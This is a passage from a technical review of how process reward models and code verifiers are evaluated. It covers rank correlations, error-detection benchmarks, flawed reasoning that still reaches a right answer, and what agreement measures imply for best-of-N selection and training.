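In one of their proofs, Zhan and colleagues convert tau into a pairwise success rate as if it were Somers' D. On that reading, a tau of 0.397 means the PRM orders 70 per cent of right–wrong pairs correctly. Common statistical software computes tau-b instead, which would raise the success rate to 78 per cent. The conversion from tau-b also depends on the share of right answers. If only four of the 32 answers were right, the same value would imply a success rate of 92 per cent (an AUC of 0.92). Reporting the AUC for each problem would have avoided this ambiguity.

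The same study reports AUCs of 0.776 and 0.615 for two PRMs. Unlike the tau, it calculated both AUCs by pooling all 42,208 finished answers across problems. The PRM with an AUC of 0.776, which also had the tau of 0.397, can use every visible word when it processes any part of an answer. The PRM with an AUC of 0.615 works from left to right and averages its internal states over the whole answer. When the researchers retrained it to use only its state at the last word, its AUC rose to 0.727.

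Before this change, the left-to-right PRM often ranked wrong answers first. In one problem, Ada adds a device that uses 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day to the 12 she already uses. At $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, her weekly bill rises by $21. The table shows three of the sampled answers.

| Final calculation | PRM score | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × $1.50 = $30 | 1.001 | No |
| (12 − 2) × $1.50 = $15 | −0.827 | No |
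| 2 × $1.50 × 7 = $21 | −0.908 | Yes |

The PRM scored the correct answer lowest of the three. It likewise ranked a wrong answer first on 639 of the 1,319 test problems, even though a right one was available.

The training data explain much of the moderate agreement on finished answers. The PRM with the tau of 0.397 was trained on answers at every stage of completion. When Zhan and colleagues retrained the same design on finished answers alone, the share of correct selections from eight candidates rose from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent. But this training left out unfinished answers, which a PRM needs to score during a search.

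The reference for each unfinished answer was the result of a single completion. To test how much this mattered, the researchers completed the same answers again. The old and new results disagreed for 21 per cent of the answers with the most words still hidden and 0.5 per cent of those with the fewest. As the number of hidden words rose, the PRM's AUC fell almost equally steeply with either set of results, so reusing the original labels doesn't explain the decline. The decline could still come from chance in the completions, because one new result is as uncertain as one old result.

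Training on better labels made little difference. The researchers trained one scorer on whether a single completion succeeded and another on the share of eight completions that succeeded. The first had an AUC of 0.816 against new completions, and the second had 0.827.

### Whole solutions and human marks

In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared a PRM with human marks on solutions that 14 language models wrote for 150 mathematical problems. The PRM labels each step valid or invalid, and a solution's score is ten times the share of its steps labeled valid. The scores' correlation with the human marks was 0.684 by Spearman's rho, 0.565 by Kendall's tau and 0.602 by Pearson's r.

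Three annotators marked each solution out of 10, and the researchers averaged their marks. The annotators gave up to seven points for covering the steps a correct solution needs and three for the right final answer. They could deduct up to one point each for repetition, an early error and a lack of rigour. Unlike an ordinary PRM, this one receives the correct final answer along with the problem, so some of its agreement with the annotators may come from checking whether a solution's final answer is correct.

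The human mark and the PRM score also measure different things. Suppose a problem needs five steps and a solution stops after two correct ones. A PRM that accepts both steps gives the solution 10, but the annotators can give it at most 7 × 2/5 = 2.8. This disagreement lowers the correlation even though the PRM judged both steps correctly. The PRM and the annotators could also give a solution similar scores while objecting to different steps.

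The tau is surprisingly close to the rho. For jointly normal scores without ties, a rho of 0.684 corresponds to a tau of only about 0.49. Ties may explain the higher tau. A five-step solution can receive only six different PRM scores, and tau-b tends to move closer to rho when there are many ties. If both sets of scores take only two values, tau-b and rho are equal.

The PRM learned from step labels produced by Gemini-3-Pro, whose scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.639 with the human marks. The PRM therefore agreed with the human marks almost as well as Gemini-3-Pro did. The 0.639 figure is probably slightly too high, because Zheng and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Pro for matching the human marks better than the other candidates did on the same 2,100 solutions.

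They also deducted points from the PRM's score for early errors and for solutions of unusual length, which raised its average Pearson correlation from 0.604 to 0.633. Some improvement was likely, because the annotators also deducted points for early errors and the researchers had tuned theirs to increase the correlation with human judgements. The result suggests that a plain average of step labels gives too little weight to where an error occurs.

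### Whole programs and executed tests

Studies of code can use a more exact reference, the share of tests passed, but they measure correlation on finished programs, so their results don't show how well a process reward model would judge individual steps.

Ficek and colleagues computed Spearman's rho for each problem and averaged the results. Four reward models had means of 0.61 to 0.68 on HE-R+ and 0.52 to 0.59 on MBPP-R+. Language models that wrote their own tests did better, with the best reaching 0.85 and 0.78. The reference was fairly thorough, averaging 764 tests per problem on HE-R+ and 109 on MBPP-R+.

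The choice of programs probably raised these correlations. The researchers used separate prompts to request correct and faulty programs. They then removed programs with the same pass rate and selected a set whose pass rates were spread as evenly as possible. For most problems, the best program passed at least 90 percentage points more of the tests than the worst. Programs sampled from a single policy would usually be closer in quality and harder to rank.

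The Aletheia experiments show how much this can matter. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained language models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. To test how well a model ranked a whole list, they had it compare the programs two at a time, ranked them by how many comparisons each won, and computed tau-b against the pass rates. All the programs in a list came from the same generator. The table gives results for their best model, which has 14 billion parameters.

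| Programs in the list | Best program chosen | Mean tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs pass at most half the tests | 88.0% | 0.60 |
| The same, but from stronger generators | 83.7% | 0.60 |
| Wrong programs pass 70–90% of the tests | 66.8% | 0.31 |

The same scorer's tau-b halves when the wrong programs are nearly right. Its average tau-b across four sets, including one with deliberately misleading changes to the programs, was 0.52. The best model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.41, and the best with 1.5 billion averaged 0.19.

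Missing verdicts can distort a rank correlation, as happened with one of the smallest models. On average, only 43 per cent of its responses contained a readable verdict. On the lists with nearly correct programs, it chose the best program 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent for random guessing. Yet its tau-b of 0.12 was the highest of any model its size. The measure of top choices counted an unreadable response as wrong, while tau-b ignored it. Researchers who use a PRM that writes out its judgements therefore need to report how often it fails to give a readable one.

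The table below lists what each of these studies compared. The differences between the coefficients don't show which scorer is best.

| Study | Scores compared | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | A PRM's scores for finished answers to one problem | Right or wrong final answer | Mean tau 0.397 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Shares of steps a PRM accepts in whole solutions | Human marks out of 10 | Rho 0.684, tau 0.565 |
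| Ficek and colleagues | Reward models' scores for programs solving one problem | Share of tests passed | Mean rho 0.52–0.68 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Programs' wins in comparisons by a language model | Share of tests passed | Mean tau-b 0.52 for the best model |

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench measures something closer to a PRM's main task. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as having none. To test a PRM, researchers choose a threshold and treat the first step that scores below it as the predicted error. If no step scores below the threshold, the solution is predicted to be correct. On a flawed solution, the prediction counts as right only if it matches the step the annotators marked.

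Let *s* be the share of sound solutions that the PRM passes, and *e* the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*se* / (*s* + *e*)

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, Pisano and Navigli's PRM with Math-Shepherd labels passed nearly every sound solution but missed nearly every error, so its F1 score there is only 7.7. Their stricter PRM with human labels scores 53.2. An ordinary average of the two shares would give the PRMs similar scores, 50.4 and 53.5.

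F1 depends on a threshold, but rank correlation doesn't. In the solution about Ana's pencils, the PRM's step scores were 0.98, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.30, and the first error was at step 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step to fall below it is step 4, so the PRM misses the error at step 2. With a threshold of 0.6, it finds the error. If we count every prefix from step 2 onwards as wrong, the AUC is 1 regardless of the threshold. This means that some threshold separates the right prefixes from the wrong ones, while F1 measures whether the chosen threshold finds the first error.

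F1 also depends on solution length. Suppose a PRM scores 97 per cent of correct steps above the threshold and 70 per cent of first errors below it, and that its mistakes are independent. It accepts all steps of a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74. It finds an error at step 6 with probability 0.97⁵ × 0.7, or 0.60, because it must also accept the five earlier steps. This gives an F1 of about 66. For 30-step solutions with an error at step 16, the same calculation gives about 42, although the PRM's accuracy on single steps is unchanged.

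An F1 score is useful to someone who needs a PRM to check solutions automatically, because it evaluates the PRM's decisions. It doesn't show whether the PRM would correctly order two flawed steps or two sound ones. A high F1 score also requires the PRM's scores to be comparable across problems, since a single threshold applies to all of them. A PRM could rank the steps of each solution perfectly and still have a low F1 score if its scores are generally lower for hard problems.

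PRMBench is another benchmark for error detection, but it tests whether a PRM can judge every step, not just find the first error. A language model altered correct solutions to introduce particular kinds of flaw, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps. F1 here has its more usual meaning, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the PRM's labels of one kind that are right) and recall (the share of steps of that kind that it finds).

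The two benchmarks can therefore give very different scores for the same behaviour. Suppose one step in ten is wrong and a PRM accepts every step. Its F1 score is about 95 for correct steps and 0 for wrong steps, so its average on PRMBench is about 47. It scores 0 on ProcessBench because it never finds an error.

A high score on either benchmark doesn't guarantee good agreement on new outputs. Pisano and Navigli's best PRM averaged 73.6 on ProcessBench in 2026, but *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark's solutions came from 12 language models released in 2024. Stronger models may make fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder for a PRM to detect.

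### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

On most flawed solutions, a scorer can do well by noticing that the final answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues removed this shortcut by building a dataset of 1,001 flawed versions of correct solutions to math problems, each of which still ends with the original answer. They checked all the modified solutions by hand. The table shows how each of the four kinds of flaw would change a correct solution to Ana's problem, whose steps give 60 pencils, then 42, then 14 for each child.

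| Flaw | Change | Number in dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The problem no longer mentions the 18 pencils Ana gives away, but the solution still subtracts them | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | The solution divides 42 by 3 before it finds the 42 | 259 |
| Missing step | The solution goes from 60 pencils straight to 14 each | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | The solution claims that 14 is right because only 14 meets the conditions | 256 |

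They tested three PRMs and a model that judges whole solutions. For the two PRMs that output numerical scores, a solution failed if any step scored below 0.5. The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The combined figure for missing premises and shuffled steps is calculated from the overall result and the number of solutions of each kind.

| Solutions | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
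| Sound reasoning, right answer | 79.3% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 93.8% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 67.8% |
| – Circular reasoning | 91% |
| – Missing premise or shuffled steps | about 65% |
| – Missing step | 49% |

The PRM detected flawed reasoning much less often when the final answer was right. Part of the gap may be because the solutions with wrong answers contained different errors, such as faulty arithmetic. The PRM also rejected 20.7 per cent of the sound solutions, so some of its correct rejections may be unrelated to the flaw the researchers introduced.

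The results at a threshold of 0.5 only narrow the PRM's rank agreement to an AUC between 0.54 and 0.93. Given a random pair of solutions with right answers, one sound and one flawed, the PRM passes the sound solution and rejects the flawed one with probability 0.793 × 0.678, or 0.54. Its lowest step scores then rank the pair correctly. It does the opposite with probability 0.207 × 0.322, or 0.07. In the remaining pairs, both solutions pass or both fail, so we don't know which has the higher score.

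The choice of threshold also makes the models hard to compare. Of the four models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught the most flawed solutions with right answers, but it also passed the fewest sound solutions. The others caught as few as 41.6 per cent of the flawed solutions and passed up to 89.8 per cent of the sound ones. An AUC for each model would show whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is better at separating sound from flawed reasoning or may just be stricter.

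A different threshold probably wouldn't catch most of the missed errors. Sun and colleagues tracked the PRM's lowest score so far at each step of a solution. For flawed solutions that the PRM passed, this score stayed above 0.8 on average, about the same as for sound solutions. A threshold high enough to catch many of these flaws would also reject many sound solutions.

Some of the disagreement may reflect the reference's strict definition of a flaw. The researchers also asked 195 people to grade solutions to school-level problems from the dataset. The participants correctly judged 74.5 per cent of the flawed solutions that had right answers, but they were close to chance on missing steps. In one solution with a missing step, Henry makes a 60-mile trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that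 the stops are 25 miles apart. It omits the step 40 − 15 = 25, which a teacher might reasonably accept.

The study also tested nine language models that reason before they grade a solution. On the flawed solutions with right answers, their accuracy ranged from 25.2 per cent for GPT o1 to 83.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5. These models received grading instructions and examples, including one of shuffled steps and one of a missing premise. The numerical PRMs can't be instructed in a comparable way, so the comparison doesn't show that PRMs are inherently worse at the task.

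Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the PRMs fail. One is that PRMs give too little weight to earlier context. In a shuffled solution, 42 ÷ 3 = 14 is correct arithmetic, and a PRM might accept it without checking where the 42 came from. This could also explain the difficulty with missing premises and missing steps, since each remaining step can look correct on its own.

The other conjecture is that Monte Carlo labels hide these flaws, as in the recovery problem described earlier. A strong model can often reach the correct answer from a solution that has a gap or steps in the wrong order.

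The researchers didn't test either conjecture by training PRMs in different ways. They found direct evidence that a right answer influences language models that grade solutions. In four such models, they replaced the internal activations for a right final answer with those for a wrong one, which reversed more than half of the models' mistaken verdicts that the solutions were valid. PRMs might respond similarly, but the experiment didn't include any. A more direct test of the Monte Carlo conjecture would be to train the same base model once on Monte Carlo labels and once on exact labels, then compare how well the two PRMs detect each kind of flaw.

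### Single steps and exact checks

Very little of this evidence compares a learned score for a step with an exact score for that step, and none of the studies discussed here measures that agreement with a rank correlation. The correlations on code are based on executable tests of whole programs, not steps. ProcessBench has step-level labels, but they come from human annotators.

Two earlier results come closer. Pisano and Navigli compared a PRM with exact labels on new planning problems, but they reported F1 scores, not a rank measure. Kamoi and colleagues did report a rank measure, with AUCs of up to 0.86 for step scores, equivalent to a Somers' D of 0.72. However, their AUCs are for mathematics in ordinary language, where formal tools can't check every step exactly.

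Existing planning data would allow the missing comparison, because they contain several scored actions from the same state. Suppose four actions have exact scores of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and a PRM gives them 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so Somers' D is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the remaining pair, it ranks a dead end (0.25) above a move that the player can still undo (0.5). With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM would reject both moves, so an F1 score based on those decisions wouldn't reveal the mistake. A beam search that kept two of the four actions would keep the dead end and discard the recoverable move.

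## What does a rank correlation imply for choosing the best of many samples?

A rank correlation measures agreement across a whole ranking, but best-of-N selection uses only the top-ranked answer. If the scores follow a particular statistical form, we can convert the correlation into an expected gain. This conversion works in some tests and fails in others, mainly because a scorer's errors on the highest-scoring answers can differ from its errors on the rest.

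### The gain when scores are normally distributed

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive the gain for true and learned scores that are jointly normal. Let *G* be an answer's true score and *P* its learned score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the answers to one problem. If their correlation is *r*, then

*G* = *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

where *Z* is a standard normal variable that is independent of *P*. Best-of-N selection depends only on *P*, so the chosen answer's *Z* is still 0 on average. It follows that

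expected true score of the chosen answer = *r* × expected highest learned score among N

An exact verifier has an *r* of 1, so a learned scorer gains *r* times as much as an exact verifier from the same number of samples. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of the true score.

| Samples | Exact verifier | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
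| 8 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 1.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 1.41 |

With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples gives a gain of 0.88 standard deviations. An exact verifier gives about the same gain with three or four samples.

Making up for a weak scorer takes many more samples, because the gain rises more and more slowly as samples are added. A scorer with *r* = 0.5 needs about 31 samples to match an exact verifier with 4, about 270 to match one with 8, and about 2,900 to match one with 16. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a shortcut, N to the power 1/*r*², which is accurate only for extremely large N. For these three cases it gives 256, 4,096 and 65,536. Before running their experiments, they registered the prediction that the shortcut would work at practical sample sizes, but it failed because the number of samples actually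 needed was 8 to 24 times smaller.

The gain also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In the earlier example of range restriction, *r* was 0.80 when the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 and 0.32 when it was 0.05. Best-of-16 would raise the true score by 0.28 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. A smaller spread reduces the gain both by lowering the correlation and by making each standard deviation a smaller change in true score.

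### Why ranks are the right input

Rescaling the learned scores can change Pearson's *r* without changing their order. For example, raising the scores to the tenth power cut *r* from 0.82 to 0.42. The formula would then predict about half the gain, even though best-of-N picks the same samples.

Reddy M and Karmakar solve this problem with the copula, which is the joint distribution of two scores after each is converted to a percentile rank. A copula is Gaussian if increasing rescalings can make the two scores jointly normal, and its parameter is their Pearson correlation after that rescaling. For scores with a Gaussian copula, they prove that the chosen answer's true score depends only on N, the copula's parameter and the distribution of true scores, not on the distribution of learned scores.

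Rescaling leaves tau and rho unchanged, so we can find the parameter by inverting the earlier formulas for normal scores:

*r* = sin(πτ/2) = 2 sin(πρ/6)

A tau of 1/3 gives sin(π/6), or 0.5. The next table applies the conversion to 16 samples, assuming that the true scores are normal.

| Tau | *r* | Gain from 16 samples | Samples an exact verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.55 | about 2 |
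| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3 to 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 10 to 11 |

The success of best-of-n selection depends on the distribution of true scores as well as on the correlation. Suppose an answer is right if its underlying quality exceeds some threshold, and the correlation *r* between quality and the learned score is 0.5. If half of all answers are right, best-of-16 with the learned score finds a right answer about 83 per cent of the time, while an exact verifier almost always succeeds. If only one answer in ten is right, the learned score succeeds about 33 per cent of the time and the exact verifier about 81 per cent. With the same correlation, the learned score achieves a much smaller share of the exact verifier's success rate on the harder problem.

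Binary (right-or-wrong) references also create ties, which make the conversion from tau to *r* inaccurate. When half the answers are right in this example, the AUC is 0.73 and tau-a is 0.23. Putting that tau into the sine formula gives an *r* of 0.35 instead of 0.5. Simulating the selection or measuring its accuracy directly is therefore safer with a binary reference.

### Tests on generated programs

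Reddy M and Karmakar tested these predictions on programs. In one experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 solutions to each programming problem. Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the solutions without running them. The true score came from running each solution on the problem's tests.

The measure of success was the retained share, which is the mean true score of the scorer's choices divided by the mean true score of the exact verifier's choices. On 60 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the weaker judge's retained share fell from 0.835 with two samples to 0.729 with 32. The stronger judge's fell from 0.855 to 0.821, a drop that could be due to chance.

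To predict the retained share for a problem, they estimated the copula's parameter from a rank correlation and simulated the selection with the observed true scores. On 21 problems with 32 samples each, the median error was 0.041, compared with 0.793 for predictions from Pearson's *r*. Pearson's *r* predicted poorly because it uses the raw scores, and the judge gave many solutions the same few high values. It was only about 0.12, yet selection by the judge retained 0.74 of the exact verifier's score.

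The contrast probably exaggerates the advantage of ranks, though. Even random selection has a retained share above 0, because on average it gets the average true score. If the solutions average 0.6 and the best one scores 1, random selection retains 0.6 with a correlation of 0. Reddy M and Karmakar compared *r* directly with the retained share in another experiment, and an error as large as 0.793 suggests that they did so here too. A fairer test would run both correlations through the same simulation.

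The other experiment used programs in an artificial language with ten instructions. A program's true score was the share of 16 inputs on which its output matched that of a hidden target program. A simple scorer, trained on 2,000 labelled programs for each task, had a Pearson correlation of about 0.50 with the true score. Selecting from 4,096 candidates with this scorer achieved only 0.32 of the score achieved with the exact verifier. Random programs scored 0.018 on average, so the baseline problem hardly affects this result.

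The retained share fell below *r* on 76 per cent of the 120 tasks. Tasks with a higher *r* still tended to have a higher retained share (Spearman correlation 0.59). Predictions from ranks were less accurate here than on the language-model judges, with a remaining error of 0.137. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to errors that follow particular features of the programs, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent.

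They had registered ten claims for this larger set of synthetic experiments. Five passed, one passed in part, three failed, and one relied on an invalid test. All three failures concern best-of-N: the shortcut formula, the use of *r* as a prediction outside the normal model, and the claim that the weak scorer's choices would eventually get worse as N grew. They made the rank-based prediction after these failures. They fixed its success criteria before calculating the result, but tested it on data they had already collected.

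This preprint's evidence on real language models covers only one model family and at most 32 samples. Half of the MBPP problems were excluded because all the sampled solutions to each had the same true score. The scorers rate whole programs, so the results don't show whether the same conversion works for a PRM whose step scores are aggregated into one score.

### Overestimation at the top of the ranking

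An answer can reach first place because it is good or because the scorer overestimates it. Choosing the maximum therefore selects for both quality and error. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, describe the simplest case, in which the learned score is the true score plus independent noise:

*S* = *G* + *e*

If the true score *G* and the error *e* are normal, and the correlation between the learned score *S* and *G* is *r*, the chosen answer's true score exceeds the average by *r*² times as much as its learned score does. With *r* = 0.5 and 16 samples, the chosen answer's learned score is 3.53 standard deviations of *G* above average, but its true score is only 0.88 above, so three quarters of the apparent gain is error.

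The same effect invalidated one of Reddy M and Karmakar's registered tests, which compared a scorer's result at the largest N with its best result over 13 values of N. The best of 13 noisy measurements is usually an overestimate, so the test could indicate a decline even if the curve was still rising.

With independent normal noise, more samples still improve the true result. They can make it worse only if some errors are large enough to dominate the top of the ranking. For example, a PRM might order answers perfectly except for a rare kind of flawed answer that makes up 1 per cent of samples. These answers have a true score of 0, but the PRM gives them the highest scores. The true scores of the other answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

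| Samples | Chance of at least one flawed answer | Expected true score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Tau for this PRM is about 0.96, which the sine formula converts to an *r* of 0.998. A Gaussian copula would therefore predict nearly perfect selection for every N. An evaluation with a few hundred answers might contain only two or three of the flawed ones, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

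Reddy M and Karmakar observed a decline of this kind in a smaller artificial language with six instructions. The true score of the learned scorer's choices started at 0.079 with one sample, peaked near 512 samples and fell to 0.104 with 2,048. An exact verifier reached 0.831. In the larger language, the weak scorer's choices scored 0.191 with 256 samples and 0.184 with 4,096, so they stopped improving but did not clearly get worse. The choices of a stronger scorer, with *r* about 0.77, improved throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357.

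Wen and colleagues also found that scorers with similar accuracy could behave differently as N increased. They used one reward model as the true scorer and others as imperfect substitutes. With one choice of true scorer, the true score hardly fell as they selected more strongly, but with another it fell for nearly all the substitutes. Independent noise can explain the first pattern but not the second.

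A scorer can greatly overrate answers that weren't written to deceive it. For each programming problem, Reddy M and Karmakar identified which of 32 ordinary samples the weaker judge overrated most. On average, the judge scored that program 0.527 above its true score. On 13 per cent of the problems whose solutions differed in quality, the judge gave 0.8 or higher to at least one program that scored 0.2 or lower on the tests.

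These figures describe the most overestimated program in each set, which best-of-N does not necessarily choose. An overrated program does no harm if a correct one scores higher. In a related experiment on 40 problems, the judge's top choice was fully correct on 34. The stronger judge selected better programs overall, even though its worst overestimates were larger, averaging 0.631.

The researchers also asked a language model to write subtly wrong programs that would deceive the judge. Most of these programs were correct, with an average true score of 0.839, so the attempt doesn't show that the judges can resist deliberate deception.

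Recalibration doesn't remove such cases. Reddy M and Karmakar fitted an increasing function that mapped judge scores to executed results, which cut the average scoring error by 29.9 per cent but didn't change the selection. The average gap for the most overrated programs widened from 0.52 to 0.76, because the judges usually scored too low and so the correction raised their scores.

### Error rates and ROC curves

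When answers are either right or wrong, we can study the top of the ranking by accepting every answer that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate *t* is the share of right answers accepted, and the false positive rate *f* is the share of wrong answers accepted. Plotting *t* against *f* for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

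*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a rule that samples N answers and returns a random one of those accepted. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the probability of accepting a sample is *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance that the rule returns a right answer is

(*tp*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

The bracket is the probability of accepting at least one answer. The fraction in front is precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches the precision. More samples can't raise it beyond that limit unless the threshold changes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains the same limit for repeated sampling until a verifier accepts an answer.

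False positives matter little when the number of samples, N, is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that they reduce the success rate by at most N*f*, where *f* is the false positive rate. If *f* is 0.1 per cent, the loss with 16 samples is at most 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 samples, the bound reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits the loss.

Two scorers can have the same AUC but very different limits. Suppose one answer in five is right. Scorer A gives a high score to 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Scorer B gives a high score to 60 per cent of right answers and no wrong ones. Both scorers give every other answer the same low score, and selection breaks ties at random. Both have an AUC of 0.8.

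| Samples | Success with A | Success with B | Exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 4 | 41% | 45% | 59% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| Very many | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The AUC exactly determines the result for two samples because it measures choices between pairs. As N grows, selection depends more on the left end of the ROC curve, where the threshold is strict and few wrong answers pass. Scorer B does better there because the answers it scores highly are always correct.

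The samples also need to contain a right answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the ROC curve with the generator's coverage of good answers to determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result. For a PRM, reporting the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N samples would show how often the policy failed to produce a right answer and how often the PRM failed to select one.

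### Do benchmark scores predict selection?

Wen and colleagues tested whether agreement measured on a fixed dataset predicts best-of-N results. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true scorer for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy, the share of answer pairs ordered correctly, on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. They then compared this accuracy with the share of the true scorer's best-of-N gain that each learned scorer achieved.

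The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.753. It was lower for a form of reinforcement learning, at 0.610. Scorers with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. The evidence is also indirect, because the true scorer was a learned model and the 90 combinations came from only ten models.

A second test used five generated answers per prompt to compute several measures of agreement. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the best-of-N result.

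| Measure of agreement | Correlation with best-of-N result |
|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.663 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | 0.656 |
| Accuracy with only two answers per prompt | 0.635 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 |

Rank correlation predicted selection about as well as accuracy did, as expected, because tau equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when there are no ties. Calibration error was a poor predictor, which is also expected when selection depends only on order. More answers per prompt helped slightly, even when the total number of answers stayed the same.

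The type of problem mattered more. Best-of-N results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on mathematical prompts, but only 0.288 with accuracy on ordinary chat prompts. Using answers from the same model as in the best-of-N test did not raise the correlation, which was 0.644 with that model's answers and 0.680 to 0.703 with those of three other models. This weakens the case for always testing on the policy's own outputs, at least when comparing several scorers. It doesn't show that a correlation measured on other models' answers can predict the size of the gain.

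The evidence is weaker for PRMs. A survey by Liu and colleagues compared six PRMs on mathematical problems, with two policies and three ways of using the scores (best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search). PRMs with higher ProcessBench scores generally did better, but Skywork-PRM-7B came first in four of the six combinations of policy and method despite a moderate ProcessBench score. With only six PRMs, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so even a fairly strong trend could be due to chance.

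The survey also cites a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench scores and best-of-N results in experiments by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. A modest correlation is plausible because, in those experiments, the PRM that was much better at finding errors was slightly worse at best-of-8 selection.

For other benchmarks, the correlation with best-of-N performance varies widely. Liu and colleagues report −0.4 to 0.4 for RewardBench and 0 to 0.7 for RMB, another preference benchmark. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N improvements on code and mathematics, but it tested only one policy.

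The Aletheia experiments test rank correlation more directly. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used 21 trained verifiers to choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 new programming problems. Random selection solved 15.63 per cent of the problems and perfect selection 26.16 per cent. The verifiers solved between 16.59 and 24.83 per cent, so the best one achieved about 87 per cent of the possible improvement over random selection.

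They then ranked verifiers of the same size twice, by their earlier tau-b with test results and by their success in this new task. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 for verifiers with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.75 for those with 7 billion and 0.99 for those with 14 billion. Ranking by the earlier top-1 accuracy instead of tau-b gave correlations of 0.68, 0.96 and 0.95. Neither measure was consistently the better predictor, and many verifiers had such similar best-of-16 results that their order was uncertain.

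To allow for this, the researchers also looked only at the 37 pairs of verifiers whose success differed significantly. Tau-b predicted the better verifier in all 37 pairs, top-1 accuracy in 35, RM-Bench in 34 and another benchmark of code scorers in 29. Tau-b and top-1 accuracy may have predicted selection better than the outside benchmarks because they were calculated from lists of programs by a single generator for the same problem, as in best-of-N.

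## Does rank agreement measured beforehand predict the result of training?

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy generates four answers to a problem and two scorers rate them as follows.

| Answer | Scorer 1 | Difference from mean | Scorer 2 | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +0.50 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
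| B | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| D | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.42 |

The scorers rank the answers identically, so rho and tau between them are 1. But B's score is above the group mean with scorer 1 and below it with scorer 2, so group-relative training makes B more likely with scorer 1 and less likely with scorer 2. Pearson's r reflects this difference, at 0.77.

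Ranking a group of answers correctly guarantees only that training encourages the best answer and discourages the worst. In a group of eight, whether training encourages or discourages each of the other six can depend on the gaps between the scores. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether rank agreement predicts the result of training, and the clearest tests come from settings where researchers know the true score throughout training.

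### Flawed verifiers compared with an exact score

Arunkumar and colleagues built such a setting, in which models explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and software can compute exactly which features decided the outcome. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination.

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if we removed any feature from the set. Suppose a program's only rule blocks interns from sending credentials to public websites. When it blocks such a request, the role, the credentials and the destination together form a minimal sufficient reason.

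To score an explanation, software first extracts the features it cites. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the largest share of a single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The exact score is

2PR / (P + R)

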